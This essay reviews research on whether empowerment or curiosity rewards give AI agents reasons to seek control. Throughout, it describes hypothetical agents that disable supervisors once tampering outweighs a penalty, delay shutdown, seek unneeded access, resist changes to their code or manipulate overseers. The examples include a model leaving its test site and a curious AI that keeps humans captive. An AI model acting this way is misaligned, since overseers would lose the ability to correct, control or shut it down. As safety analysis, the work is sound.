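The size of the penalty it takes to deter an agent depends on its discount factor. Suppose that disabling a supervisor would give the agent $\Delta$ extra bits at every step from then on, that each bit adds $\beta$ points to its reward, and that tampering costs $C$ points once. Tampering pays if

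$$\frac{\beta\,\Delta}{1-\gamma} > C$$

Removing the visible random veto gains the agent half a bit per step. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is worth 0.5 points in total, so a penalty of 1 point is enough to deter the agent. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it is worth 5 points, and the same penalty is too small. An engineer who raised the discount factor to improve the agent's planning could therefore make a previously safe bonus unsafe without changing its weight. The penalty also has to be unavoidable. If the supervisor issues it, the agent might avoid the penalty by disabling the supervisor first.

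Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent rewarded only for empowerment has no such competing concerns. Most agents with an empowerment bonus also have other rewards, which may or may not discourage them from undermining oversight. A reward for finishing a task quickly, for example, might add to the incentive to remove a supervisor who causes delays.

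### Whether optimal agents maximize empowerment anyway

So far the argument applies only to agents whose designers chose to reward empowerment. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues much more broadly that an ideally intelligent agent maximizes empowerment as it learns, and that power-seeking can follow directly from this as well as from the pursuit of reward.

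The argument starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reward-seeker. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience and finds the best action across all of them, which would take infinite computation. Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant by Elliot Catt and colleagues, learns to predict its own behavior instead of searching every plan. It keeps a weighted mixture of possible policies, $\zeta$, and with enough experience it performs as well as AIXI's optimal policy, $\pi^*$.

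The derivation has five steps:

1. An observer could calculate empowerment from the true probability of each action sequence in hindsight, given the result.
2. The agent has to guess these probabilities, which lowers its estimate by an amount that depends on how wrong the guess is.
3. Hayashi and Takahashi identify the true hindsight probabilities with the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and the guess with the agent's mixture $\zeta$.
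4. The estimate then equals
$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{est}} = \mathcal{I} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i\right)\right]$$
where $\mathcal{I}$ is true empowerment and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they match.
5. As Self-AIXI learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the gap closes. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent is maximizing its empowerment.

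The conclusion doesn't follow, because closing the gap makes the estimate accurate without raising $\mathcal{I}$. An agent at the dead end of a corridor can improve its estimate until it reaches 1.58 bits without leaving the dead end. Hayashi and Takahashi add that maximizing reward "often requires" seeking states with more control. This may be true of many rewards, but it is a separate claim, and their equations don't prove it.

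The claim can't hold for every reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step it spends at the dead end and nothing anywhere else. The optimal policy is to go there and stay. Self-AIXI would learn to predict this policy perfectly, so the gap would be zero, but its empowerment would be less than half of what it would be on the open floor. If it instead earned the point for being switched off, optimal behavior would leave it with no empowerment.

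The third step also has a problem. Hindsight probabilities depend on what happened after an action, whereas a policy chooses the action based on what happened before it. If the two are the same, learning the result of a single action reveals nothing new about which action the agent took, so one-step empowerment is zero in every state. Over several steps, the formula measures how much earlier observations influence later actions, which is plasticity, the influence in the opposite direction from empowerment.

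Hayashi and Takahashi also report that an agent with the empowerment term still ends up with AIXI's reward-maximizing policy, and that a designer can reduce the term's weight so that external reward eventually dominates. If so, any power-seeking that remained would come from the external reward. Their work contains no experiments and assumes unlimited computing power.

Hayashi and Takahashi describe an agent choosing between two regions with the same immediate reward, one where it would have a lot of control and one where it would have little. An agent that maximized only the immediate reward would be indifferent, while one with an empowerment bonus would choose the region with more control. This shows the more modest point that adding the bonus can create a motive for power, but not that intelligence creates one by itself.

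### Power as a means to most goals

The better-known argument about power-seeking AI treats power as an instrumental goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in 2021. They defined the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

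$V^*_R(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy would earn starting from $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in $s$ and rescales the result to a per-step average.

Suppose an agent can move to any of $k$ states but must stay in the one it chooses, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of these $k$ rewards averages $k/(k+1)$, and this average is the agent's power.

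| Final states available | Power | One-step empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.97 |

As an agent gains options, its empowerment keeps growing, but its power levels off because once it has plenty of good options, another adds little. A shut-down agent has no empowerment but still has a power of 0.5, because some reward functions reward being off.

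Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain symmetries, states with more options have more power for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, among all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favor the state with more options as favor the state with fewer. If an agent could choose between shutdown and three other final states, shutdown would be best in only a quarter of the arrangements. But an agent with one known goal may need few of those options, unlike an agent rewarded for empowerment.

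Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), points out that an arbitrary reward function tends to encourage power-seeking under the conditions of the theorems, but that designers don't choose reward functions arbitrarily and usually try to write good ones.

Thorstad develops this into one of three objections, arguing that shuffling an agent's rewards reveals little about what that agent will do. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. His second objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and the theorems don't show that an agent that does the first would do the second.

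In his remaining objection, designers replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland were large enough, the theorems would imply that most reward functions favor going there. Either the danger is easy to fix this way, or sophisticated agents would see that all those states are much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to their behavior.

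These objections apply differently to an agent that earns reward for empowerment. The designer has written its reward function, so what most reward functions would encourage is irrelevant. Such an agent also does count states, so Dreamland would attract it. With 1,000 states, each reachable from every other in one step, Dreamland would offer 9.97 bits of empowerment over any horizon. But in the world that records which of four actions the agent takes at each step, the agent would have more than that after five steps. To remain attractive, Dreamland would have to grow very quickly with the agent's horizon. An agent inside it would still lose everything if someone shut Dreamland down.

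An agent might also come to value survival for its own sake by mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that confuses reward with value, and so treats steps toward a goal as valuable in themselves. If a person wants the agent to shut down, it may learn to credit itself for useful steps toward shutdown, which gives it a reason to stay on and keep taking them. Here neither the person's goal nor the designer's formula rewards survival, so inspecting them would not reveal the problem.

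### Influence over other agents

Overseers are agents too, and some rewards give an agent a direct interest in what others do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for influencing one another's actions. Each agent earns $r = \alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is its reward from the game and $c$ is its influence. To calculate $c$, the program asks how the other agents' choices would have changed if the agent had acted differently:

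$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\right]$$

The first distribution is agent $j$'s behavior given what agent $k$ did, and the second averages over what $k$ might have done. Suppose $k$ moves or stands still with equal probability, and $j$ walks north 90% of the time if $k$ moves and 10% of the time if $k$ stands still. Then $k$ receives a reward of 0.53 bits. On average, this reward equals the mutual information between the agents' actions.

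Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games in which agents collect apples and do best as a group if they cooperate. Agents with the reward helped their groups collect more. In one run, an influencer learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple, so its movements signaled apples that a neighbor couldn't see.

In another experiment the agents sent messages, and the influence reward applied only to the messages. In one game, training worked best when the part of the network that chose messages received no game reward. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages has to be helpful, because a listener trained on its own game reward can ignore messages that don't help it. They acknowledge that an agent rewarded for influence through actions might affect others in uncooperative ways.

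An agent rewarded for influence would earn reward from an overseer who reacts to it, if the program counts the overseer's actions, and would earn nothing from a disabled one. For example, if the overseer vetoed one kind of request and approved another, an agent that chose between them at random would earn 1 bit per step for controlling the vetoes. The danger would be that the agent provoked or manipulated its overseer, rather than that it escaped.

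Agents that maximize only their own empowerment may compete instead. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv studied two agents acting on one environment and found that usually only one can have its maximum influence at a time. Suppose two agents each have a switch, and a lamp lights when exactly one switch is on. If the first agent leaves its switch alone, the second controls the lamp completely and has 1 bit of influence, but if the first flips its switch at random without telling the second, the second has no influence.

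*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* likewise treats other agents' actions as interference. In one simulation, an elastic cord joined the tips of two pendulums. Each had its own motor and acted to maximize its control over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually swung upright and held the other down. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could stand upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum would.

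The other simulation contained 125 agents that tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbors. Without an empowerment drive, they all ended up heading the same way, and each lost most of its control over its own direction. When they maximized their own empowerment, they resisted aligning and formed two streams moving in opposite directions. In earlier work by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, agents that maximized the number of different views they could see in the future formed a cohesive flock. What the agents sense can therefore determine whether seeking options splits them up or brings them together. Salge and colleagues (2013) likewise conclude that the outcome of selfish empowerment maximization depends heavily on the scenario.

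None of these simulations includes an overseer. They suggest that an agent would compete with its overseer if both acted on the same thing and one's actions made the other's less effective, and that the result could depend on which was stronger. They give no reason to expect competition over things the overseer's actions don't affect.

### Measurements in language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner also estimated empowerment in language-model agents, using recordings of them playing text games, browsing websites and using customer-service tools. They measured effective empowerment, which is how much the actions an agent actually takes reveal about its later situation. One network scores how well a later observation fits the current one, and another does the same with the agent's action as an additional input. The difference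 between the scores is the estimate. In games small enough to calculate empowerment exactly, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order.

Agents with more effective empowerment generally did better at their tasks. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, empowerment in a grid game fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, and performance also fell. On the web-browsing test, empowerment and task reward were closely related for three of the four types of site, but not for the fourth, an online shop, possibly because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page.

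In the experiment most relevant to oversight, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before they could manage an online shop. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a memory of its previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.268 bits when agents typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when they typed invalid ones. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second number reflects error in the estimate. Most of the difference came from the password, which makes sense because a correct username is useless without it.

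Song and colleagues suggest that monitors could use such scores to detect when an agent gains access to a restricted system, without listing every such moment in advance. This use is promising, but the scores don't show that the agent wanted access for its own sake. The agent had to log in to do its job, and nothing rewarded it for empowerment. The estimate would have risen in the same way for an agent that wanted only to finish the task.

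High scores can also reflect mistakes. On tasks involving the discussion site Reddit, one of Alibaba's Qwen models left the test's copy of the site for outside websites, such as the real Reddit, in 40% of its attempts. This raised its empowerment estimate even though it failed the tasks. The model may have typed Reddit's address because it had seen it so often, rather than to escape the test environment. In a customer service simulation for a shop, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented many invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message.

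Researchers could test whether an agent has a drive for control by offering it access that its task doesn't require. Some of this access would give the agent many new options and some almost none, but all of it would be described in equally tempting terms. If the agent repeatedly gave up task reward to get the access with more options, and kept doing so when those options couldn't help with any later task, that would be evidence of the drive.

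## Whether curiosity alone leads an agent to seek control

A curious agent with no reward for keeping its options open might still acquire access that its task doesn't require, because it could learn something from that access. Its curiosity would then look like a drive for control. Researchers can distinguish the two by looking at what a curious agent does when learning would reduce its control, and at how much control it needs in order to learn.

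### Ice and lava

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares agents with different intrinsic rewards in the same small grid world. The rewards included novelty, information gain, empowerment, and information gain combined with empowerment. Agents started in a corner behind a bottleneck of walls and lava, and could step forward or turn left or right. Walls blocked them, ice made them slide unpredictably, and lava killed them and ended the episode. The simplest agents, called tabular, kept counts of what happened at each position and facing direction. Each ran for 10,000 steps in five separate rounds.

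The tabular agent with the information-gain reward discovered the most, but it often died. It could learn nearly everything about an ordinary cell in one visit but needed many visits to learn the odds of sliding on the ice, so it kept going back there and slid into the lava. The empowerment agent stayed at its starting point and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the world and avoided the ice once it learned that it had little control there. It made the most discoveries per death.

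The empowerment agent's caution came partly from the design. Mantiuk and colleagues calculated its empowerment only one step ahead. On any cell without ice, even facing a wall, the agent had three actions with three predictable results, which gives $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, so it had nothing to gain by moving. Its model also initially treated all outcomes as equally likely in places it had never visited, so it estimated zero empowerment there. The block-world agents that bridged lava looked 15 steps ahead and were much more adventurous.

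Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the test with Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of the world from images. With the empowerment reward, Dreamer explored its corner room but never got through the bottleneck. Combining empowerment with information gain helped less than it had for the tabular agents. In other worlds, where obstacles appeared or moved at random, the empowerment agent roamed constantly to keep its influence, while the information-gain agent fixated on the random movements and stayed near its start. Curiosity and empowerment produced different behavior throughout, but neither made the agent range farther in every world.

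These experiments are good evidence that a curious agent can take risks that an agent protecting its options would avoid. They are weaker evidence about how a curious agent would treat a permanent shutdown, because death only sent the agent back to the start.

### Giving up control for an answer

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine that makes an agent choose between knowledge and control. The machine has a display and an alarm, which will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

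- Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dead.
- Play keeps the display working but doesn't reveal the answer. The agent's buttons determine which digit appears, in a random color.

The agent can observe the alarm in either mode and can't affect it.

An agent that maximizes empowerment always chooses play, because the working display gives it an average of half a bit of empowerment per step (1 bit at every other step), and it would have none after inspection. An agent that maximizes discounted information gain always chooses inspection. It starts out believing the alarm is as likely to ring as not, so inspection yields 1 bit immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9, inspection yields a discounted total of 1.68 bits and play yields 1.27, because an agent in play mode learns about the alarm only by waiting.

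The agent prefers inspection only because it discounts later knowledge. Without the discount, both modes would yield 2 bits in the long run, since an agent that waits forever approaches certainty about the alarm.

The result also depends on what "curiosity" means. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent rewarded for surprise chooses play, because the random colors keep surprising it. An agent rewarded for rarely seen observations also chooses play if its reward covers enough steps. Both agents keep control of the display only because control comes with the noise they are rewarded for seeing.

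Viteri and colleagues prove that a reward for information gain need not contain a hidden reward for control, because an agent can maximize it by giving up control for good. The proof assumes agents that maximize their rewards perfectly, in a machine designed so that they must give up control to gain knowledge. It doesn't show how often agents face such a choice in the real world. If the machine revealed its answer only to an agent that had first obtained a key, the same curious agent would have a reason to get the key.

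### Staying alive because death is boring

In many video games, an agent has to survive to see anything new. Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone and removed the signal that normally marks the end of a game, because that signal can reveal what the designer wants. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent rewarded only for each step it stays alive will get a high score. Without the signal, losing the last life was like any other change on the screen.

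The agents still learned to avoid dying. Death returned them to the start of the game, where they earned little reward because they had seen it so often that they could predict it well. In *Breakout*, for example, a new game brings back the full, familiar wall of bricks. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. It received no reward for winning fights, but the bosses probably blocked its way to places it had not seen.

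This is the clearest experimental evidence that curiosity can make survival an instrumental goal, but the goal is conditional. Burda and colleagues write that a curious agent avoids death "only if it is boring", so an agent would have a reason to die if dying took it to an unfamiliar level. Similarly, Mantiuk and colleagues' information-gain agent often died because its reward favored the ice beside the lava over safety.

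The same reasoning suggests that a curious AI's attitude to being switched off would depend on what happened afterwards. If its overseers paused it and later let it carry on from the same point, it would lose only time. But if they always restarted it in the same familiar state with its memory erased, it would lose the chance to continue from where it had got to.

In another experiment, Burda and colleagues had curiosity-driven agents control both paddles in the tennis game *Pong*. The agents didn't try to beat each other, and their rallies grew longer until they broke the software running the game. The background began to cycle through random colors, and the game stopped responding to the paddles. A reward for control would have given the agents a reason to avoid this outcome, but the reward for prediction error led them to it.

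### Agents that seek only knowledge

Theorists have also studied agents whose only aim is to learn. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces the reward of AIXI, an idealized reward-seeking agent, with the aim of exploring its world completely. Orseau calls the resulting agent "completely autonomous", meaning that it needs no teacher to give it rewards. The term does not imply that the agent resists control.

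Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also from 2011, give a version of this agent that tries to make the following sum as small as possible by a set time in the future:

$$\rho(h) = \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} \rho(q)$$

Here $h$ is everything the agent has done and observed, and $\rho(q)$ is the weight it originally gave to a possible world $q$. Suppose the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely worlds, and each yes-or-no answer rules out half of the remaining worlds. After ten answers, only one world is left, and the sum has fallen from 1 to 1/1,024.

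Ring and Orseau then gave this agent and several others access to a "delusion box", a program that can replace whatever reaches the agent's sensors. An agent that seeks reward uses the box to feed itself the maximum reward forever, and one that seeks correct predictions uses it to feed itself predictable input. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. In a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explained that an agent can't fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put in.

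A knowledge-seeker can make progress only by getting information from the world itself. This is usually a strength in a learning system, but it also removes an easy way to satisfy the agent. A reward-seeker with a delusion box needs nothing from the outside world except its own safety.

Ring and Orseau next consider an agent whose surroundings can rewrite its program. The knowledge-seeker then has to prevent changes to its code so that it can keep choosing informative actions. They don't discuss human overseers, but a correction by an overseer could be such a change. An agent that cared only about survival might stop exploring and stay somewhere safe forever, but a knowledge-seeker would keep exploring because it would learn nothing by staying there.

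Orseau acknowledged in the interview that the original knowledge-seeker was vulnerable to the noisy TV problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes this "entropy-seeking" agent from an "information-seeking" one that maximizes expected information gain. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al.) shows that the information-seeking agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

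A permanent shutdown would be a trap for a curious agent, since it could never learn anything afterward. Lifelong confinement in a room it already understood would be another. By contrast, Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent rewarded for being able to predict everything could jump into a trap where every observation was the same, since its predictions would be perfect from then on.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it behaves as its designers intended and doesn't deceive itself. Their argument doesn't settle whether people could correct such an agent or would be safe near it. They also study idealized, uncomputable agents and argue for most of their results informally.

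### Time, instruments and access

A simple limit on learning explains why an agent with an unlimited appetite for knowledge would seek resources. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts that the agent could learn about, and suppose that each observation can carry at most $b$ bits. After $T$ observations $O_1, \dots, O_T$, its expected information gain satisfies

$$I(\theta; O_{1:T}) \le \min\left(H(\theta),\; bT\right)$$

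Suppose a robot can check one fact per minute with its sensor, and there are 1,000 independent facts to check, each as likely to be true as false. If its owner switches it off after 100 minutes, it can learn at most 100 bits. It could learn up to 200 bits if it ran for 200 minutes, or if it had a sensor that could check two facts at once. The robot therefore has reason to delay the shutdown and to acquire the better sensor.

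If only 50 of those facts were within its reach, the robot could learn them all in 50 minutes. A shutdown after an hour would then not reduce the number of facts it learned, and a better sensor would only help it learn them faster. To learn more, it would need access to something new, such as a locked laboratory or a restricted computer network.

An agent seeking empowerment would want many of the same things as a curious agent, but the two would differ once there was nothing left to learn. Suppose a robot already has a complete and reliable record of everything in a locked room. The key would still increase its empowerment by letting it move things around, but would teach it nothing new. If the robot had no such record, a window or camera feed could satisfy its curiosity without giving it any influence over the room.

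An agent may have to intervene to find out what causes what. If it has only seen a lamp lit while nobody touched the button, it can't tell whether the button would turn the lamp off. It could learn this by pressing the button itself, or just as well by watching a person who is willing to press it. An overseer who ran the experiments the agent needed would remove much of the agent's reason to seek control over equipment.

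These differences matter most when curiosity is limited. A robot learning its way around one building may soon have little left to learn, and a small curiosity bonus may never outweigh its task reward. An artificial general intelligence trying to understand the whole universe would, in practice, always have more to learn. More time, better instruments and wider access would nearly always help it, so its instrumental desire for control could last as long as a control drive would. Its overseers might still be able to tell the two motives apart more easily than it seems, by offering it knowledge without influence and influence without knowledge.

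Some curiosity rewards give an agent another reason to prolong its learning. Viteri and colleagues compare an experiment that reveals four yes-or-no facts at once with one that reveals only three of them, one at a time. Information gain is higher for the first experiment, by 4 bits to 3. A reward for the total change in the agent's probabilities is higher for the second, by 3 points to 1.875, because several moderate changes in belief add up to more than a single large one. An agent with that reward would choose the second experiment, even though it takes longer and teaches the agent less.

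Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that 13 language models generally scored lower on curiosity beyond their assigned task than on power-seeking.

### Exploration that destroys the explorer

Curiosity can also make an agent lose the control it already has. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state back to any other, so no mistake is permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption. It considers "asymptotically optimal" agents, which are guaranteed to eventually perform as well as anything could from their current position, in any world that a computer could simulate. It proves that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated.

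The proof for the strongest version of this guarantee runs as follows:

1. However often a plan has failed, there is a possible world in which trying it once more brings the maximum reward forever.
2. An agent with the guarantee can't ignore that possibility. In any situation that keeps coming up, it therefore tries every plan infinitely often.
3. If destruction remains within reach, one of those plans has at least some fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent.
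4. The chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid eventual destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction. A person or machine that can no longer do anything dangerous has also lost much of its ordinary ability.

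The theorem assumes that the agent's world doesn't offer nearly maximum reward forever. It also applies only to agents with this very demanding guarantee. Ordinary curious agents don't have it, and neither does AIXI, which may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, that stops exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. An uncertain action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give 1. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the action still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 is only 1 in 103, and another try lowers the expected reward, so an agent that explores for the sake of reward has good reason to stop.

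This is compatible with the finding that an information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, because that agent avoids a trap when it expects to learn less by entering it. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing plans that it considers almost certainly fatal, in case one of them leads to endless reward. Either agent can still fall into a trap that it has no reason to expect.

People use a lot of background knowledge when they explore. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the theorem, one commenter objects that trying a new food or meeting someone new is not much of a gamble, because a person generally knows what to expect. The theorem concerns agents that must succeed in every possible universe, and a brain-like AGI that had learned a good model of our own would not need to test everything. It would still face real risks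 at the edge of its knowledge, where curiosity rewards are highest.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. Mentee is more likely to hand control to the mentor, who then chooses the next actions, when it expects to gain a lot of information. They prove that, under certain conditions, Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor. In a simple simulated world with permanent dangers, it did better than both its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

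Mentee shows that an agent can get the information it needs by giving up control when it has the most to learn. This requires a mentor who avoids disasters, though the mentor doesn't have to be an expert. As Mentee learns, the probability that it hands over control falls toward zero, so the oversight isn't permanent.

### Would a maximally curious AI value people?

Some technologists hope that curiosity would make an advanced AI protect humanity. When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and would favor humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed some of the first curious artificial agents around 1990, had already made a similar argument. He expected curious machines to be fascinated by life and by the civilization that produced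 them, at least until they understood both.

The argument that a curious agent would preserve humanity has some merit. People are complicated, they keep producing new ideas, and nobody can recreate a civilization after destroying it. An agent that valued how much it could learn over a long period would have a reason not to destroy something it didn't yet understand, much as an information-seeking agent avoids traps that would end its learning.

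Critics, including the writer Scott Alexander, replied that an AI could find people interesting without treating them well. The formula for information gain supports their point, because it has no term for anyone's welfare. An AI rewarded only for information gain would cause a famine if that taught it 5 bits about human behavior and asking people questions taught it 1 bit in the same time.

Curiosity would also give an AI reason to keep people around only if it could learn more from them than from using their land, energy and materials for something else. Nothing in the reward favors people as a subject, so Byrnes's worry that curiosity alone might leave a machine studying the shapes of clouds applies here. Schmidhuber's own qualification raises a further problem, because an AI that came to understand people well enough would learn little more from them.

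A curious AI might keep some people alive for a very long time, because they would go on changing and surprising it. But it would not need eight billion of them and would have no reason to let them overrule it. Human extinction would deprive it of a source of information, though it might avoid that loss by keeping a small population in captivity for experiments.

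## Whether humans and animals have a drive for control apart from curiosity

A brain-like AGI would copy the way brains learn. If people learn through curiosity without a general drive for control, the AGI could probably do without one too. But if the brain's learning depends on a control drive, leaving it out might make the AGI less capable.

### One general drive or many specific ones

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that a general empowerment drive explains much of what people value. Natural selection favors animals that reproduce, but a newborn's brain can't plan for reproduction, which is about a hundred billion neural clock cycles away. It needs a nearer goal that will help with almost anything later, and Cannell thinks that goal is empowerment. He derives the desires for power, knowledge, status and fun from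 it. He also derives curiosity from it, since an agent that predicts the world better can control it better. The main exceptions are sexual attraction and the related mechanisms of love and altruism.

Byrnes replies in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022) that people have no drive for empowerment as such, because infants can't realistically calculate which actions would give them the most options. In his view, people instead have many specific innate drives that together approximate one. They also learn that some things, such as skills and allies, are useful for many purposes.

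One of Byrnes's examples is fear of heights, which protects empowerment because falling off a cliff would end a person's options. The fear protects evolutionary fitness equally well, and Byrnes doesn't see what empowerment adds to the simpler explanation that the fear prevents falls. Similarly, a vengeful person may gain influence because others learn not to cross them, but they don't get angry in order to gain influence.

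Byrnes says he likes having money because he has used it to get other things he likes, and he doesn't think an innate drive is involved. Cannell accepts that people learn the value of money, but he thinks they learn it so quickly because they already want more options.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree most clearly about status. Byrnes believes people have an innate status drive, while Cannell believes children acquire one. On Cannell's account, babies learn to move their limbs because a general learning signal rewards control over anything important. Their parents' beliefs also affect what happens to them, and the signal rewards control over hidden facts about a parent's mind in the same way as hidden facts about an arm. Children therefore learn to influence what other people think of them.

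Cannell also describes a chasing game between his young dog and cat. At first, they attacked each other about equally often. The cat then learned that it nearly always lost at wrestling and ended up pinned to the floor, where it could do very little. It began to run away, and to ambush the dog only from places where it could escape. Cannell explains this with a single drive to avoid states with few options, which he finds simpler than a separate drive for each kind of trap.

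Byrnes agrees that the cat has obvious reasons to avoid being pinned, but asks why it plays at all when it could rest. He thinks young animals have an innate drive to play-fight because the practice makes them better fighters as adults. Cannell's explanation also leaves out the restraint both animals show, such as the cat keeping its claws partly in. He accepts that explaining this restraint requires something more, perhaps an animal form of empathy.

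Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than their slogans suggest. Byrnes once proposed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of code, and Cannell replied that this sounded reasonable. Cannell also mostly agrees that curiosity is innate. They still disagree about whether humans and animals also have a general drive for control. Byrnes thinks a machine could do without one, because a curious machine that can reason would work out that having options is useful.

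### Observations that would favor either view

An empowerment drive can act only on what an animal knows or has learned, so behavior that appears before the animal could know its benefits supports Byrnes's view. He cites baby mice, which run from a bird-like shape the first time they see one. He also notes that newborn bats flap their arms constantly, long before they can fly, while newborn humans don't. Cannell replies that bats' arms are built for flapping and babies' arms for flailing, so a general drive would lead them to practice different movements.

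Researchers could test this by raising young bats away from other bats and recording what their flapping achieves. If the bats flapped far more often than they made other movements with the same amount of effect, a specific drive to flap would be the better explanation. Byrnes assumes that bats raised alone do flap, but says he hasn't checked.

Behavior that persists after it has stopped being useful is also evidence for specific drives. Someone standing on a thick glass floor at the top of a tower may know they can't fall and still be terrified. A drive that tracked the person's real options would not explain the fear, though a habit learned from other heights might.

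The genetic evidence for an innate status drive has another possible explanation. Byrnes argues that people differ in how much they care about status partly because of their genes, which suggests that the drive is innate. Cannell answers that genes could instead set the balance between curiosity and a general control drive, which would affect how much status-seeking a child learns.

The best evidence for Cannell's view would come from a form of control that evolution could not have prepared an animal for. Suppose one rat has a lever that makes a click, and a second rat hears the same clicks but can't cause them, so the sound soon becomes familiar to both. If the first rat kept pressing for weeks without food or any other benefit, and gave up something it liked to keep the lever, a general control drive would explain this well. If it lost interest once it could predict the result of every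 press, curiosity would be enough to explain its behavior.

### Wanting information that changes nothing

In 2009, the neuroscientists Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let monkeys choose between two colored targets by looking at one. Either choice later brought a large or a small amount of water, with equal odds. After one target, the monkey saw a symbol that showed which amount was coming, while the symbol after the other target revealed nothing. The informative symbol carried 1 bit of information about the amount of water, but the monkey's choice of target carried none because it didn't affect the amount.

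The monkeys preferred the informative target. Some dopamine neurons responded both to signs of a larger drink and to signs that information was coming. *To know or not to know?*, a review of research on animal curiosity, reports that monkeys and people want such information more when they are more uncertain, and value it more when it arrives earlier. An agent maximizing discounted information gain would behave the same way.

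The monkeys may have wanted early news because they enjoyed looking forward to the reward, rather than because they wanted knowledge. *The value of what's to come* explains similar preferences in people by this pleasure, which early good news can increase. In brain scans, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the pleasure as people waited, and dopamine regions responded when a cue changed what they had to look forward to. Offering early news about unpleasant outcomes would help separate the two explanations, because only a curious animal should still want it. Either way, control over the outcome doesn't explain the preference.

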